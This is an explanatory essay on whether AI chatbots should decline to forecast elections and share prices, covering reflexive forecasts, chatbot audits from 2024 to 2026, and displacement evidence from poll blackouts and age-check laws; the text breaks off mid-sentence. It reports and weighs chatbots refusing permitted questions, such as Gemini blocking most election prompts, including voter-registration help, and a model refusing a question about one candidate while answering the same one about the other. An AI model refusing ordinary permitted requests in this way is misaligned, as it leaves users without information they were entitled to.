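# Where people go when AI chatbots decline to forecast elections and investments

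## Which forecasts chatbots decline, and how a forecast can change its outcome

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to predict who will win an election or whether a share price will rise. Chatbots decline some of these questions, and people disagree about whether they should. Some argue that a product with hundreds of millions of users should not make forecasts, because a forecast that reaches so many people can change the event itself. Critics of refusal reply that people who get no answer will turn to less careful sources, such as influencers or paid channels of trading tips. Others think a forecast that states its uncertainty is better than either no forecast or an overconfident one.

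### Four ways to reply

In October 2026, a voter might have asked whether the Democrat Troy Jackson or the Republican Susan Collins would win Maine's Senate race. An investor might ask whether shares in the chipmaker Nvidia will be worth more in a year. The replies below use invented wording to illustrate real types of reply.

| Type of reply | The Maine Senate race | Nvidia shares in a year |
|---|---|---|
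| Refusal | "I don't predict election results." | "I can't predict share prices." |
| Redirection | "I don't make predictions, but here are the latest polls." | "I can't say, but this page lists analysts' price targets." |
| Hedged answer | "Jackson has perhaps a 55% chance. The polls are very close." | "Perhaps 60% likely to be higher, though a fall of a third would be no great surprise." |
| Flat prediction | "Jackson will win." | "Yes, they will go up." |

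In a refusal, the chatbot declines to give a forecast. In a redirection, it also gives no forecast of its own but points to a search page, a poll, or a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) asked chatbots where to place a bet, in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, they found that chatbots do send people to such markets. A hedged answer gives a forecast with its uncertainty, as a probability or as a range with reasons, while a flat prediction leaves the uncertainty out.

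Actual replies are less clear-cut than the table. For Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here’s What They Said*, an October 2026 post on a political newsletter, Justin Hart asked Claude and ChatGPT to write scenes from a television drama in which a news anchor announces the winner of a real race. Claude declined some of these requests, and ChatGPT declined none. On the Maine race, Claude attached a note that read, "I can't know how the real Maine Senate race will turn out". With that note, Claude refused, or mostly refused, to give a forecast that had been requested as fiction.

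The journalist Sharyl Attkisson put the question more directly to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. *AI* (Attkisson, 2026) printed the reply, which predicted that Jackson would win Maine by 50.5% to 49.5% and made similar calls in other close races. The reply opened with a warning that all of this was "pure speculation", but that hedge was not very informative. The figures are vote shares, so they don't show whether Jackson's chance of winning is 52% or 70%. Someone skimming the list would come away with a winner's name for each race, much as from a flat prediction.

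### How a forecast moves the thing it forecasts

A forecast can change an election result or a share price because people who hear it may act on it when they vote or trade, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. Reflexive influence, the effect of a forecast on its own outcome, can make the predicted outcome more or less likely.

Suppose shares in a small company trade at $2, and few change hands on a normal day. Someone with 50,000 followers announces that the price is going to $3, and several hundred followers place orders that morning. There are not enough sellers at $2, so the buyers have to offer more, and by noon the price is $2.60, although nothing about the company has changed. The forecast has come partly true because people believed it, a pattern that the sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. Once new orders stop coming and the early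 buyers sell, the price can fall back towards $2, leaving the people who bought at $2.60 with losses that paid for the early buyers' gains.

Election forecasts, by contrast, can be self-defeating. Suppose candidate A has 1,000,000 supporters, candidate B has 960,000, and 60% of each group normally votes. A wins by 600,000 to 576,000. But if A's supporters hear that victory is certain, some may decide that voting isn't worth the queue. If their turnout drops to 57% while B's stays at 60%, A loses by 570,000 to 576,000.

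In the same example, whether the forecast changes the result depends heavily on how many people hear it. If only one in ten of A's supporters hears it, or about 60,000 likely voters, more than 24,000 of them would have to stay home to change the result, which is implausible. A forecast from a source that nearly everyone consults could change the result by making each supporter only slightly less likely to vote.

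A little notation helps to separate influence from error. Write *p* for the published probability that A wins, and *w*(*p*) for the real probability once people have heard *p* and reacted to it. Without reflexive influence, *w*(*p*) is the same number whatever the forecaster publishes. In the self-fulfilling case it rises with *p*, and in the self-defeating case it falls. Suppose A's chance would be 70% if nobody published anything, and every ten points of published probability take two points off it:

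*w*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.2*p*

A forecaster who publishes 70% will be wrong, because publication lowers the candidate's real chance to 56%. A forecaster who allows for this reaction can instead publish the number at which *w*(*p*) = *p*, which here is about 58%. The real chance then settles at that number, so the forecast is accurate, but publishing it has still lowered the candidate's chance by 12 points.

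### Two harms, and the question that goes elsewhere

For this reason, it helps to distinguish two harms. A bad forecast can hurt the person who acts on it, such as the late buyer at $2.60 or someone who bets $100 on a candidate whose chances a chatbot overstated. A forecast can also influence the election or the market itself, which affects people who never saw the forecast.

A forecast can hurt the person who relies on it without affecting the outcome, and vice versa. A wildly wrong stock tip can badly hurt someone with $500 without moving the stock's price. A well-founded forecast of a comfortable win can keep thousands of voters at home, though none of them has lost money or believed anything false. The two problems also need different remedies, because better forecasting protects the person who relies on the answer but does not particularly protect the election.

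A refusal keeps the chatbot from causing either harm on that occasion, but the person may still get a forecast from another source. This is displacement, and the displacement rate is the share of people refused a forecast who then get one elsewhere. If a chatbot turns away 100 people and 30 of them find a forecast on a betting site or in a video, the rate is 30%. No known study has followed people from a refused forecast to their next source, so the actual rate is unknown. The evidence on displacement comes from similar cases, and the similarity needs checking each time.

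### Election questions, from 2024 to 2026

The companies' handling of election questions changed a good deal between the last two American campaigns. In March 2024 Google began to limit which election questions Gemini would answer. CNBC's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* quotes the company as saying it acted "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic". The limits also affected questions that didn't ask for a forecast. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, asked Gemini whether Joe Biden should win a second term and how to register to vote in the United Kingdom. Gemini replied to both that it was still learning how to answer and that the user should try Google Search. According to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine*, Google announced restrictions across its other generative AI products, including the AI summaries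 above its search results, about two months before the presidential vote.

The fullest measurement of how well the restrictions worked is *Chatbots* (2024) by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that audits algorithms. It found that Gemini blocked election prompts 98% of the time and Microsoft's Copilot 50%, while the web version of ChatGPT had no extra blocking for elections. Copilot's refusals varied greatly by language. In tests around the 2024 European Parliament election, Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* found that Copilot answered no questions in English or Portuguese and referred people to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In other languages it refused only some questions, with no pattern the testers could make out.

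AI Forensics also found that the safeguards on Gemini's website were missing from its API, the channel through which outside software calls the model. Gemini's refusals therefore came from a layer added to the website, and people who used the same model through the API did not encounter them.

None of these tests concentrated on forecasts, but Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked for them repeatedly. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, they gave 12 models a fixed survey almost every day from July to November 2024. It asked who would win the presidency and included questions about each state and the electoral vote. Many models refused to predict the result. The researchers used APIs, though, and given what AI Forensics found about Gemini, the websites most people use may well have refused more often.

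The refusals were also rather shallow. Models that would not name a winner would often estimate how voters were going to answer an exit poll, and Cen and colleagues used those estimates to work out what the models implied about the result. In a two-candidate version, suppose a model expects 48% of all voters to give a certain answer, 90% of Harris voters and 10% of Trump voters. If *x* is Harris's share of the electorate, then

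0.48 = 0.90*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)

and *x* is 47.5%, which amounts to a forecast that Trump wins. Different exit-poll questions implied different winners, even for the same model. So the refusals were probably not holding back a confident and coherent forecast. In 2024 there may not have been one to hold back.

By 2026 Google had reversed course and let Gemini answer election questions. Prem and Kshirsagar, who reviewed the election policies of the main AI companies, describe a general move towards answering. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports a quick check in June in which Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode answered, but ordinary Google Search still left AI text out of its election results. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that in February 2026, in private browsing, Google's AI stopped writing summaries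 for election queries and supplied only links.

There is little evidence on how chatbots handle requests for election forecasts, as distinct from other election questions. Prem and Kshirsagar sort election queries into four types, none of which is forecasts: how to vote, live results, information about candidates and ballots, and the production of campaign material. The most sweeping claim about forecasts comes from Evertune, a marketing firm that helps brands show up in chatbot answers. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports on 63,000 prompts that the firm ran in July 2026 across ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's search features, and states that none of these products would forecast a winner. By the firm's own account, however, the prompts covered the top issues for voters nationally, the parties' positions on those issues, the top issues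 in Georgia's Senate race, and the two Georgia candidates' positions, not who would win. Evertune may also have asked some forecasting questions, but it does not describe them, so its claim should carry little weight.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that chatbots differ in how they handle requests for forecasts. Grok, which Evertune did not test, gave Attkisson a winner in every close race. ChatGPT wrote its fictional projections without objecting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study in which all the chatbots commonly cited betting markets when asked who was winning a race, passing on a forecast without making one. The evidence does not include a count of how often ordinary consumer chatbots in 2026 decline a direct question about who will win.

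Better counts exist for a related request, advice on how to vote. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a study in which people in five states with close Senate races sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. When participants named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers (0.3%) before the election. About a week after the election, when the question was in the past tense, it did so in 34 of 616 (5.5%). A recommendation is not a forecast, and a chatbot can give one and decline the other in the same conversation. The increase is consistent with the idea that ChatGPT is most guarded while an answer could still affect a vote, though the change in wording could also explain some of it.

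### Investment questions

Chatbots are less strict about share prices than about elections. A chatbot asked whether a stock will rise usually explains what could push the price up or down, may mention what analysts expect, and adds that none of this is financial advice. This description is based on ordinary use of the products rather than an audit like the election tests, so it is less certain than the figures above. In many countries, giving personal investment advice for pay requires a licence or registration, which gives companies an obvious reason to include the disclaimer. The disclaimer addresses the first of the two harms, a loss to the person asking, but not the second. If thousands of people get the same favourable account of a thinly traded share, their orders move the price whether or not they read the disclaimer.

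### The reasons the companies give

When Gemini turned people away in 2024, its replies said that it "can make mistakes" and suggested Google Search in the meantime. A page at San Diego State University preserves these replies. AI Forensics had found such mistakes in another chatbot, Copilot, which made factual errors in 30% of its answers to simple election questions. The group reports that Microsoft and Google added their refusals after that finding, related work on disinformation, and a request for information from the European Commission.

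Accuracy is still the leading reason in 2026, alongside neutrality. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), Google's vice president for trust and safety, stresses reliable information from official sources. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) asks for answers that help people reach their own conclusions "rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint". In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises to provide reliable voting information, stay politically neutral, and not manipulate users or hide facts to nudge them. Refusing is no longer automatically the safe choice when OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias because, as Bernard points out, both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against a model.

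None of the three statements mentions forecasts of who will win or cites their effect on the outcome as a reason to decline them. The promises not to steer or nudge come closest, but they concern changing what voters think of the candidates. A forecast can keep voters at home by making the race look decided, even if their opinions of the candidates stay the same.

The concern that a forecast could change its outcome does appear in one place, the models' own refusals. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used the 2024 survey data to examine models' replies when they declined to predict how voters would rate the candidates. Some replies cited the uncertainty of the future, and others cited a concern about influencing voters. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time, often replied that it aimed to avoid "partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes".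 That wording probably doesn't reflect a considered company policy on election influence, because the same model refused the question about Kamala Harris but answered the identical one about Donald Trump. Parikh and colleagues do, however, suspect that deliberate guardrails caused the refusals.

As chatbots get better at forecasting, the case for declining weakens if companies are worried that the forecasts might be wrong, but strengthens if they are worried about influencing the outcome, because more people will believe and act on predictions from a chatbot with a good record.

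## The case that declining to forecast reduces influence

In its strongest form, the argument that refusals reduce the influence of forecasts has four premises:

1. Forecasts change how people vote and trade.
2. A popular chatbot gives its forecast to millions of people and pushes them all in the same direction.
3. People give that forecast more weight than a tip from a stranger.
4. Finding another forecast takes effort, and many people who meet a refusal won't bother.

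If all four are true, a refusal removes a large push in one direction and leaves a smaller, more scattered one.

Scattering people across different sources matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose a million small investors each misjudge a share and trade $100 too much or too little. If their mistakes are independent, the typical total error is $100 × √1,000,000, or $100,000. If they all make the same mistake because they read the same answer, the total is $100 million.

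However, investors' mistakes cancel out much less if they are even slightly correlated. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two investors' mistakes, the typical total is about $10 million. People who leave a chatbot for influencers and trading channels probably don't form independent opinions, since many of those sources follow the same news. A refusal would then spread out influence less than the argument assumes.

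### Forecasts and votes

The most direct evidence that election forecasts can keep people from voting comes from two experiments in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020). In the first, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about an imaginary Senate race. They saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning, or both. The two numbers summarised the same polling, with an expected 55% of the vote corresponding to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw only the 87% expected 64.6%, a landslide. About 93% said they would vote, whichever numbers they saw, but saying so took no effort.

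The second experiment therefore charged people to vote. In each of five rounds, 1,171 players joined a team, saw a forecast, and chose whether to pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. The forecasts were random. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower at 70–30 odds than at even odds, and 6.9 points lower at 90–10. The projected vote share, which players saw alongside the odds, had no detectable effect.

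Drops of that size could decide a real election. Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7% in 2016, after forecasters put her chance of winning the presidency at 70% to 99%. But the game left out party loyalty, habit and door-to-door campaigning, and Westwood and colleagues call for field experiments.

In *One in a Million* (2017), Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues describe showing voters either the closest or the most lopsided recent poll before the 2010 elections for governor in 13 American states, then checking official records to see who voted. The polls changed what people believed about the race but not whether they voted. The researchers repeated the test in 2014 with postcards to about 80,000 households, and could rule out a turnout difference of more than 0.8 percentage points between households shown the close poll and those shown the lopsided one.

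These results conflict less than they seem to. Gerber and colleagues showed people polls, which report vote shares rather than probabilities such as an 87% chance of winning, and vote shares had no detectable effect in the game either. Many of the postcards may also have gone unread. A chatbot might well answer with a probability, so the game is closer to a chatbot's forecast in format, but the field experiments are closer to a real election in everything else.

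Even a real fall in turnout changes the winner only if it is larger on one side. Players in the game voted less when their team was far ahead or far behind. In the earlier example, candidate A had 1,000,000 supporters to B's 960,000 and lost because turnout fell only on A's side. If turnout fell from 60% to 56.6% on both sides, A would still win, by 566,000 votes to 543,360.

Westwood and colleagues suspect that the effect was lopsided in 2016 because the sites that published probabilities had left-leaning audiences. A chatbot with users in every party would spread the effect more evenly, so the enormous reach cited as the danger would also make the effect less likely to change the election result.

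The forecast also has to be confident while the race is close. If a forecaster is calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, this is unusual because it would put most very close races near 50%. At those odds, the game gives little reason to expect people to stay home.

Forecasts may also change whom people vote for. India holds many elections in phases over several weeks, and exit polls from the early phases used to reach people who had yet to vote. A ban on publishing exit polls before voting ended took effect in February 2010. *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?* (Chatterjee and Kamal, 2019) compares places that voted in phases with places that voted on a single day, before and after the ban. In the phased places, the winner's vote share rose by about 2.9 points in state elections and 3.5 points in national ones, relative to the single-day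 places. Chatterjee and Kamal attribute this to an underdog effect, in which some later voters had turned away from the front-runner while exit polls were public.

The ban is a rare test of withholding forecasts from a whole electorate, but the estimates of its effect aren't solid enough to be strong evidence for the argument. Only one of the four states in the state comparison, Bihar, voted in phases. Without adjustments for factors such as population and literacy, the estimate from that comparison shrinks to 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The national comparison includes only one election after the ban, in 2014, when a surge of support brought Narendra Modi to power. If that surge was stronger in the states that vote in phases, it would look just like an effect of the ban. Turnout rose in the state elections but did not clearly change in the national ones.

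Studies elsewhere more often find a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leader. UCLA Anderson Review describes work by Pons and Tricaud on 22,557 French elections, which found that published rankings of the candidates led some voters to back the front-runners. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, a survey experiment, found that people were more likely to vote for a party when they learned it was gaining, with no underdog effect.

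The largest estimated effect on turnout also comes from France. Westwood and colleagues cite a study which found that turnout fell by 12 points in overseas territories that voted after exit polls had come out. An exit poll is close to a final result, however, so a forecast made weeks earlier would probably lower turnout by much less.

Forecasts probably move some votes, but the effects in ordinary campaigns look small, and their direction seems to vary from country to country.

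### Simon's argument

The forecaster in the earlier example allowed for voters' reactions by publishing about 58% instead of 70%. It isn't obvious that such a number always exists. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to a forecast and so invalidate it. Correcting the forecast doesn't obviously help, since people will react to the correction too. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that a corrected forecast can stay accurate after people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof.

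Let *x* be the share of the vote that a forecaster publishes for a candidate, and *R*(*x*) the share the candidate gets once voters have reacted. Now consider the gap

*R*(*x*) − *x*

The gap can't be negative when the forecast is 0%, because nobody gets less than 0% of the vote, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 100%, because nobody gets more than 100%. If *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump, the gap must be zero for some forecast from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who publishes that forecast will be right, even though voters have reacted to it.

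*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), an article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, claims to refute the proof. The proof assumes continuity, and an obvious objection is that votes come in whole numbers. In an electorate of millions, though, the gaps between possible vote shares are tiny.

Perdomo's proof in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) does not require continuity. The forecaster can choose partly at random between nearby forecasts and learns from repeated trials. The upper bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. That is encouraging for someone who makes thousands of similar forecasts a year, but a presidential election comes once every four years, and voters may react differently each time.

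An accurate forecast can still influence the result, as the 58% forecast did, and with a strong enough bandwagon effect it can decide the winner. Suppose two candidates would tie if nobody published a forecast, and each point by which a forecast differs from 50% moves the vote two points in the same direction, up to a limit of four. A forecast of 54% for A would be exactly right, because the bandwagon would carry A to 54%. A forecast of 46% for A would also be exactly right, and B would win. Real voters almost certainly don't react that strongly, but the example shows why accuracy doesn't prove that a forecast had no influence. Perdomo makes the related point that a forecast can match outcomes on average and still be undesirable, because a different forecast would have led to different outcomes.

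### One answer and many investors

Chatbots certainly have the reach that the argument requires. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million users by mid-2025, and cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors (private individuals) used generative AI for investment decisions. It is less clear that chatbots push all these people in the same direction.

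Chatbots largely recommend similar stocks. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four favoured a small number of large technology companies. ThinkAdvisor reports that a version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 stocks and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia throughout. Gemini's portfolios were narrower, with a median of 4.5 stocks, according to Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*.

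News coverage seemed to drive the chatbots' stock choices. The companies in the portfolios averaged 156,800 articles, against 16,500 for a typical listed firm. Once Carlin and colleagues allowed for the kinds of stock involved, the portfolios earned no statistically significant extra return. There is also a limit to what one company can achieve by declining, because if ChatGPT declines, the user can get much the same portfolio from Gemini.

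Answers to other questions vary more. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied the advice that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gives people about managing their savings. The model favoured diversified funds, with a smaller share in stocks as people aged, but its advice also varied with the person's gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. About two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended stock holdings arose because men and women wrote different prompts. In the 2024 election survey, even a single model's answers could imply different winners. So the premise that everyone is pushed in the same direction fits requests for stock picks much better than requests for general advice or, at least in 2024, election forecasts.

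Chatbots' stock picks might also have little effect on prices. If a million people each invested $1,000 in the portfolio that ChatGPT suggested, about $190 million would go into Nvidia, where tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares trade on an ordinary day. The same amount would sharply raise a small company's share price, but small companies seldom get enough news coverage to be included in the portfolio.

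Chatbots therefore steer many users toward the same shares, but mostly toward those whose prices are hardest to move. This may still add to existing crowding. CFA Institute (2026) cites work by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh that found evidence of this after ChatGPT's release. The risk to prices looks greater when many people ask about the same small company by name.

ChatGPT's outages offer a more direct way to measure its effect on trading. He compared trading in 2,340 American stocks during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day over the previous week. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages. Measures of disagreement between investors rose, and prices became about 9% less volatile. The largest proportional fall, 27.5%, was in price movements shared by stocks across the whole market. He concludes that ChatGPT makes small investors' mistakes more alike, so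 fewer of them cancel out.

He also found that when ChatGPT was available, prices tended to rebound three to five days after heavy retail selling, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. This evidence is weaker because the pattern is clear only for selling, and several of the differences between outages and normal times are only marginally statistically significant. He also couldn't see what investors had asked. Some may have wanted a forecast and others a summary of an earnings report.

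If He is right about the bounce, it also supports the common objection that prices correct themselves. The market recovers within a week, although someone who sold too cheaply has still lost money. But a voter who stayed home because the race looked safe can't vote after the election is over, which is a reason to take even a small effect on turnout more seriously than a temporary effect on prices.

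Other researchers view the effect on markets more favourably. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, Chong describes a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao of eight ChatGPT outages in 2023. Total trading volume fell by roughly 10%, and it fell more among professional investors than among private ones. The researchers think the benefits of using ChatGPT in trading may outweigh the risks. Chong also cites a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, during which investors' holdings became more correlated. If ChatGPT caused herding, the holdings would be expected to become less correlated.

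Similar trades aren't necessarily bad, either. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, private investors began to trade more like professionals around companies' earnings calls. If investors trade alike because they have understood the same report correctly, prices become more accurate.

### Trust

The evidence that people give a chatbot's forecast unusual weight is thinner. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined investors' use of a large Chinese AI platform. The data covered more than 1.7 million queries, according to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*. When the platform gave a favourable answer that users found useful, the stock tended to do better the same day, especially if users gave the answer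 a thumbs-up or shared it. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, doesn't take this as proof that the answers moved prices, because the chatbot mostly repeated existing market sentiment. Users kept returning when earlier answers had matched the stock's later performance, so trust may well grow as forecasts improve.

An error in 2018 suggests how much a forecaster's good reputation can matter. On the night of the congressional elections, a fault in the live model at FiveThirtyEight, a well-known forecasting site, put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 60%. Their odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues treat this as a sign that traders followed the forecast, though some traders may have misread the same early vote counts that skewed the model's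 estimate.

None of this compares a chatbot with the source a person would otherwise use. Someone who has watched the same influencer every week for three years doesn't see them as a stranger and may trust them more than ChatGPT.

### The effort of looking elsewhere

The outages are also evidence about whether people give up when a chatbot doesn't answer. If every investor had switched at once to another chatbot or website and traded as before, retail volume would not have fallen by 5.6%. Some people evidently stopped, at least for a while. But the outages He studied lasted about 100 minutes on average, and some investors may have just waited until the next morning to trade.

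A refusal also differs from an outage because the chatbot is still available and the user can reword the question in a few seconds. During an outage, ChatGPT can't explain an earnings report or compare two companies either, so trading could fall even if nobody missed its forecasts. Studies of other bans are better evidence of how many people give up.

The people who stop looking after a refusal may be the ones a forecast would have influenced least. Suppose 100 people ask whether a share will rise, of whom 80 are curious and 20 have money ready to invest. If a refusal stops 70 of the curious people but only 5 of the investors, 75 people go without a forecast, but 15 of the 20 who could have moved the price still get one. This objection is weaker for elections, because someone who asks who will win out of curiosity may still have a vote.

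## The case that declining sends people to worse sources

Critics of refusal worry most about people like the 15 investors in that example, who still get a forecast after the chatbot declines. Someone with money to invest has to decide what to do with it whether or not a chatbot helps, so they still want a forecast and can easily find one online. The sources most eager to supply one are often the least careful, because a forecaster with a reputation to protect will hedge or decline, while a seller of trading tips loses little by sounding certain. If this is right, a refusal removes the best available answer and leaves people to choose among worse ones.

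Versions of this argument are older than chatbots. Mark Pack's *No, opinion polls shouldn't be banned* argues that banning good information about elections leaves the field open to bad information. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) goes further, claiming that laws like Britain's age checks for adult websites "systematically drive users from regulated, compliant platforms to unregulated, non-compliant ones" and achieve nothing else except surveillance.

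However, the argument depends on both how many people go elsewhere and how much worse their next source is. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a forecast, and a substitute would do each of them three times as much harm as the chatbot's answer. Refusing all 100 still reduces the total harm if no more than 33 of them go to the substitute.

The argument also assumes that the chatbot's forecast would have been better than the sources people use instead. That was doubtful in 2024, when models were inconsistent, but it is more plausible as chatbots improve.

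For evidence, people who make this argument usually turn to cases in which a government or a company restricted something else.

### Poll blackouts

Many countries ban the media from publishing opinion polls just before an election. These bans are the closest legal parallel to a chatbot declining to forecast an election, because they withhold much the same information.

A 1977 French law banned the publication of polls in the week before each round of voting. According to ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, newspapers respected the ban for many years. But in the 1997 parliamentary elections, *Le Parisien* and a regional paper published polls anyway. *Libération* got around the ban by linking from its website to a Swiss newspaper, the *Tribune de Genève*. *France Soir* printed a poll before the second round.

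Article 19's *Laws and Regulations Restricting the Publication of Electoral Opinion Polls* (2003), a survey by a free-expression group, describes what followed. The polling regulator prosecuted the newspapers, but France's highest judicial court held that the 1977 law violated freedom of expression. The French Senate then studied the law and also found it flawed because journalists could still see the polls and rely on them in their reporting, while their readers could not see them. It concluded that foreign publication, by satellite or internet, undermined any blackout. A new law in 2002 cut the ban on opinion polls to 24 hours.

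Exit polls also got out during the shorter blackout. Writing on Inforrm, a media-law blog, the barristers Caoilfhionn Gallagher and Jonathan Price describe how this happened in the final round of the 2017 presidential election, when the media had to stay silent from midnight on Friday until 8pm on Sunday. Well before lunch on Sunday, Swiss and Belgian outlets were reporting exit polls on websites open to anyone in France. French social media users shared the figures, often in code, under the hashtag #RadioLondres, a reference to wartime broadcasts from London. They risked fines of up to €75,000, but Gallagher and Price had seen no reports of prosecutions.

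The 2017 French election is good evidence that substitutes are easy to find, but it does not show that they are worse. Gallagher and Price quote the academic Chris Game, who argues that a ban on reputable polls would leave people with disreputable ones from the internet. But the French voters who went looking found figures from the *Tribune de Genève* and Belgium's public broadcaster, RTBF, which gave Emmanuel Macron a strong lead over Marine Le Pen and turned out to be highly accurate. It is also unclear how many people saw these figures, since a hashtag can be busy on election day even if most voters never come across it.

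Britain's restrictions seem to work better. ACE Project reports that the media widely respect a voluntary practice of not reporting opinion polls on election day, and Gallagher and Price knew of no British equivalent of #RadioLondres. British broadcasters could not publish polls on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum until voting ended, but some people got the information privately. Parallel Parliament's *The Politics of Polling*, a transcript of a House of Lords debate, includes a speech describing a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that hedge funds had used private polls to make millions. This displacement was unfair to other investors, but it probably had little effect on the referendum, because a few dozen traders who knew the likely result could hardly have changed it with their own votes.

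The polling industry generally opposes blackouts. In 2018 a House of Lords committee declined to recommend one, although 16 of the EU's 28 countries had some form of ban, according to another transcript from Parallel Parliament (2018). The British Polling Council, which represents pollsters, welcomed the decision. The committee thought a ban would increase the risk of misinformation and of leaks from private or foreign polls, according to Research World's *Polling & Politics*. That is a prediction, and a better test would compare how well informed voters were in the 16 countries with a ban and the 12 without one.

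Esomar and the World Association for Public Opinion Research surveyed the rules on publishing polls in 157 countries and found that 46% limited publication before elections (Research Live, 2023). Esomar's director general said that polls give decision makers and the public reliable measures of opinion, though Esomar's members sell polls and so have an interest in the question. Even without a blackout, voters may not always get careful information, since respondents in 43% of the countries rated the quality of news reporting about polls as low or very low.

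Canada tried a milder remedy after its Supreme Court struck down a 72-hour blackout on polls in 1998. The court ruled that way partly because the government could have required the media to explain how each poll was done. Article 19 reports that under the law that followed, whoever first publishes a poll must give details such as who paid for it, when it took place and its margin of error. The ban on new polls now covers only election day.

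### Age checks on adult websites

American age-verification laws are a more useful test, because researchers have measured where people went. Since January 2023, 25 states have required adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18, usually with official identification. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked visitors from nearly all of these states instead of checking their ages. Its rival XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open. Much as critics of refusal describe, the more compliant supplier withdrew and the less compliant one remained easy to reach.

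The most cited figures come from *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). Lang, Listyg and colleagues registered their method in advance and used Google Trends, a public record of how often people search for a term. They used data from states without age-verification laws to estimate what searches would have been if the laws had not passed. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below the estimate and searches for XVideos were 48.1% above it. Searches for VPNs, which make a device appear to be somewhere else, were 23.6% above the estimate, and searches for "porn" were 4.3% above it.

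It is tempting to conclude that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. But 51% is a share of Pornhub's searches and 48.1% is a share of XVideos's searches, so the two numbers can't be compared without knowing how many searches each site had. Suppose there were 1,000 weekly searches for Pornhub in a state, so that a 51% fall removed 510 of them:

| Earlier searches for XVideos | Extra searches after a 48.1% rise | Extra searches as a share of the 510 lost |
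|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 481 | 94% |

The same two percentages are consistent with a displacement rate of 19%, 94% or some other figure, even if every extra search for XVideos came from someone who had given up on Pornhub. The rate can't be calculated from Google Trends, which scales each term to that term's own busiest week and does not publish counts.

Searches also don't measure visits directly, although Lang and colleagues found that searches for both sites closely tracked independent estimates of their traffic. Google works out where people are from their internet connection, so someone who reached Pornhub through a VPN would seem to have left the state, and some of the 51% may never have stopped using the site.

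A later version of the study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same percentages. Both versions state that the laws probably reduced overall consumption, which people tend to leave out when they cite the study as evidence of displacement. The 2025 abstract stated that people adapted "primarily" by moving to sites without age checks, but the 2026 abstract omits the word "primarily". The calculations look sound, since a replication described in *Generalized synthetic control*, from the documentation of the statistical software package mlsynth, reproduced three of the four main estimates almost exactly and came close on the other. A separate analysis by the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks, so the changes outlasted the first days of a block.

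An actual rate did not appear until June 2026, when Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers. The owners had agreed to install tracking software, and the records kept each device in its home state even when the owner used a VPN. Brown and colleagues could therefore follow time spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, all in the same unit. In the second month after Pornhub's withdrawal, the time that people used to spend on sites that complied with the laws divided as follows:

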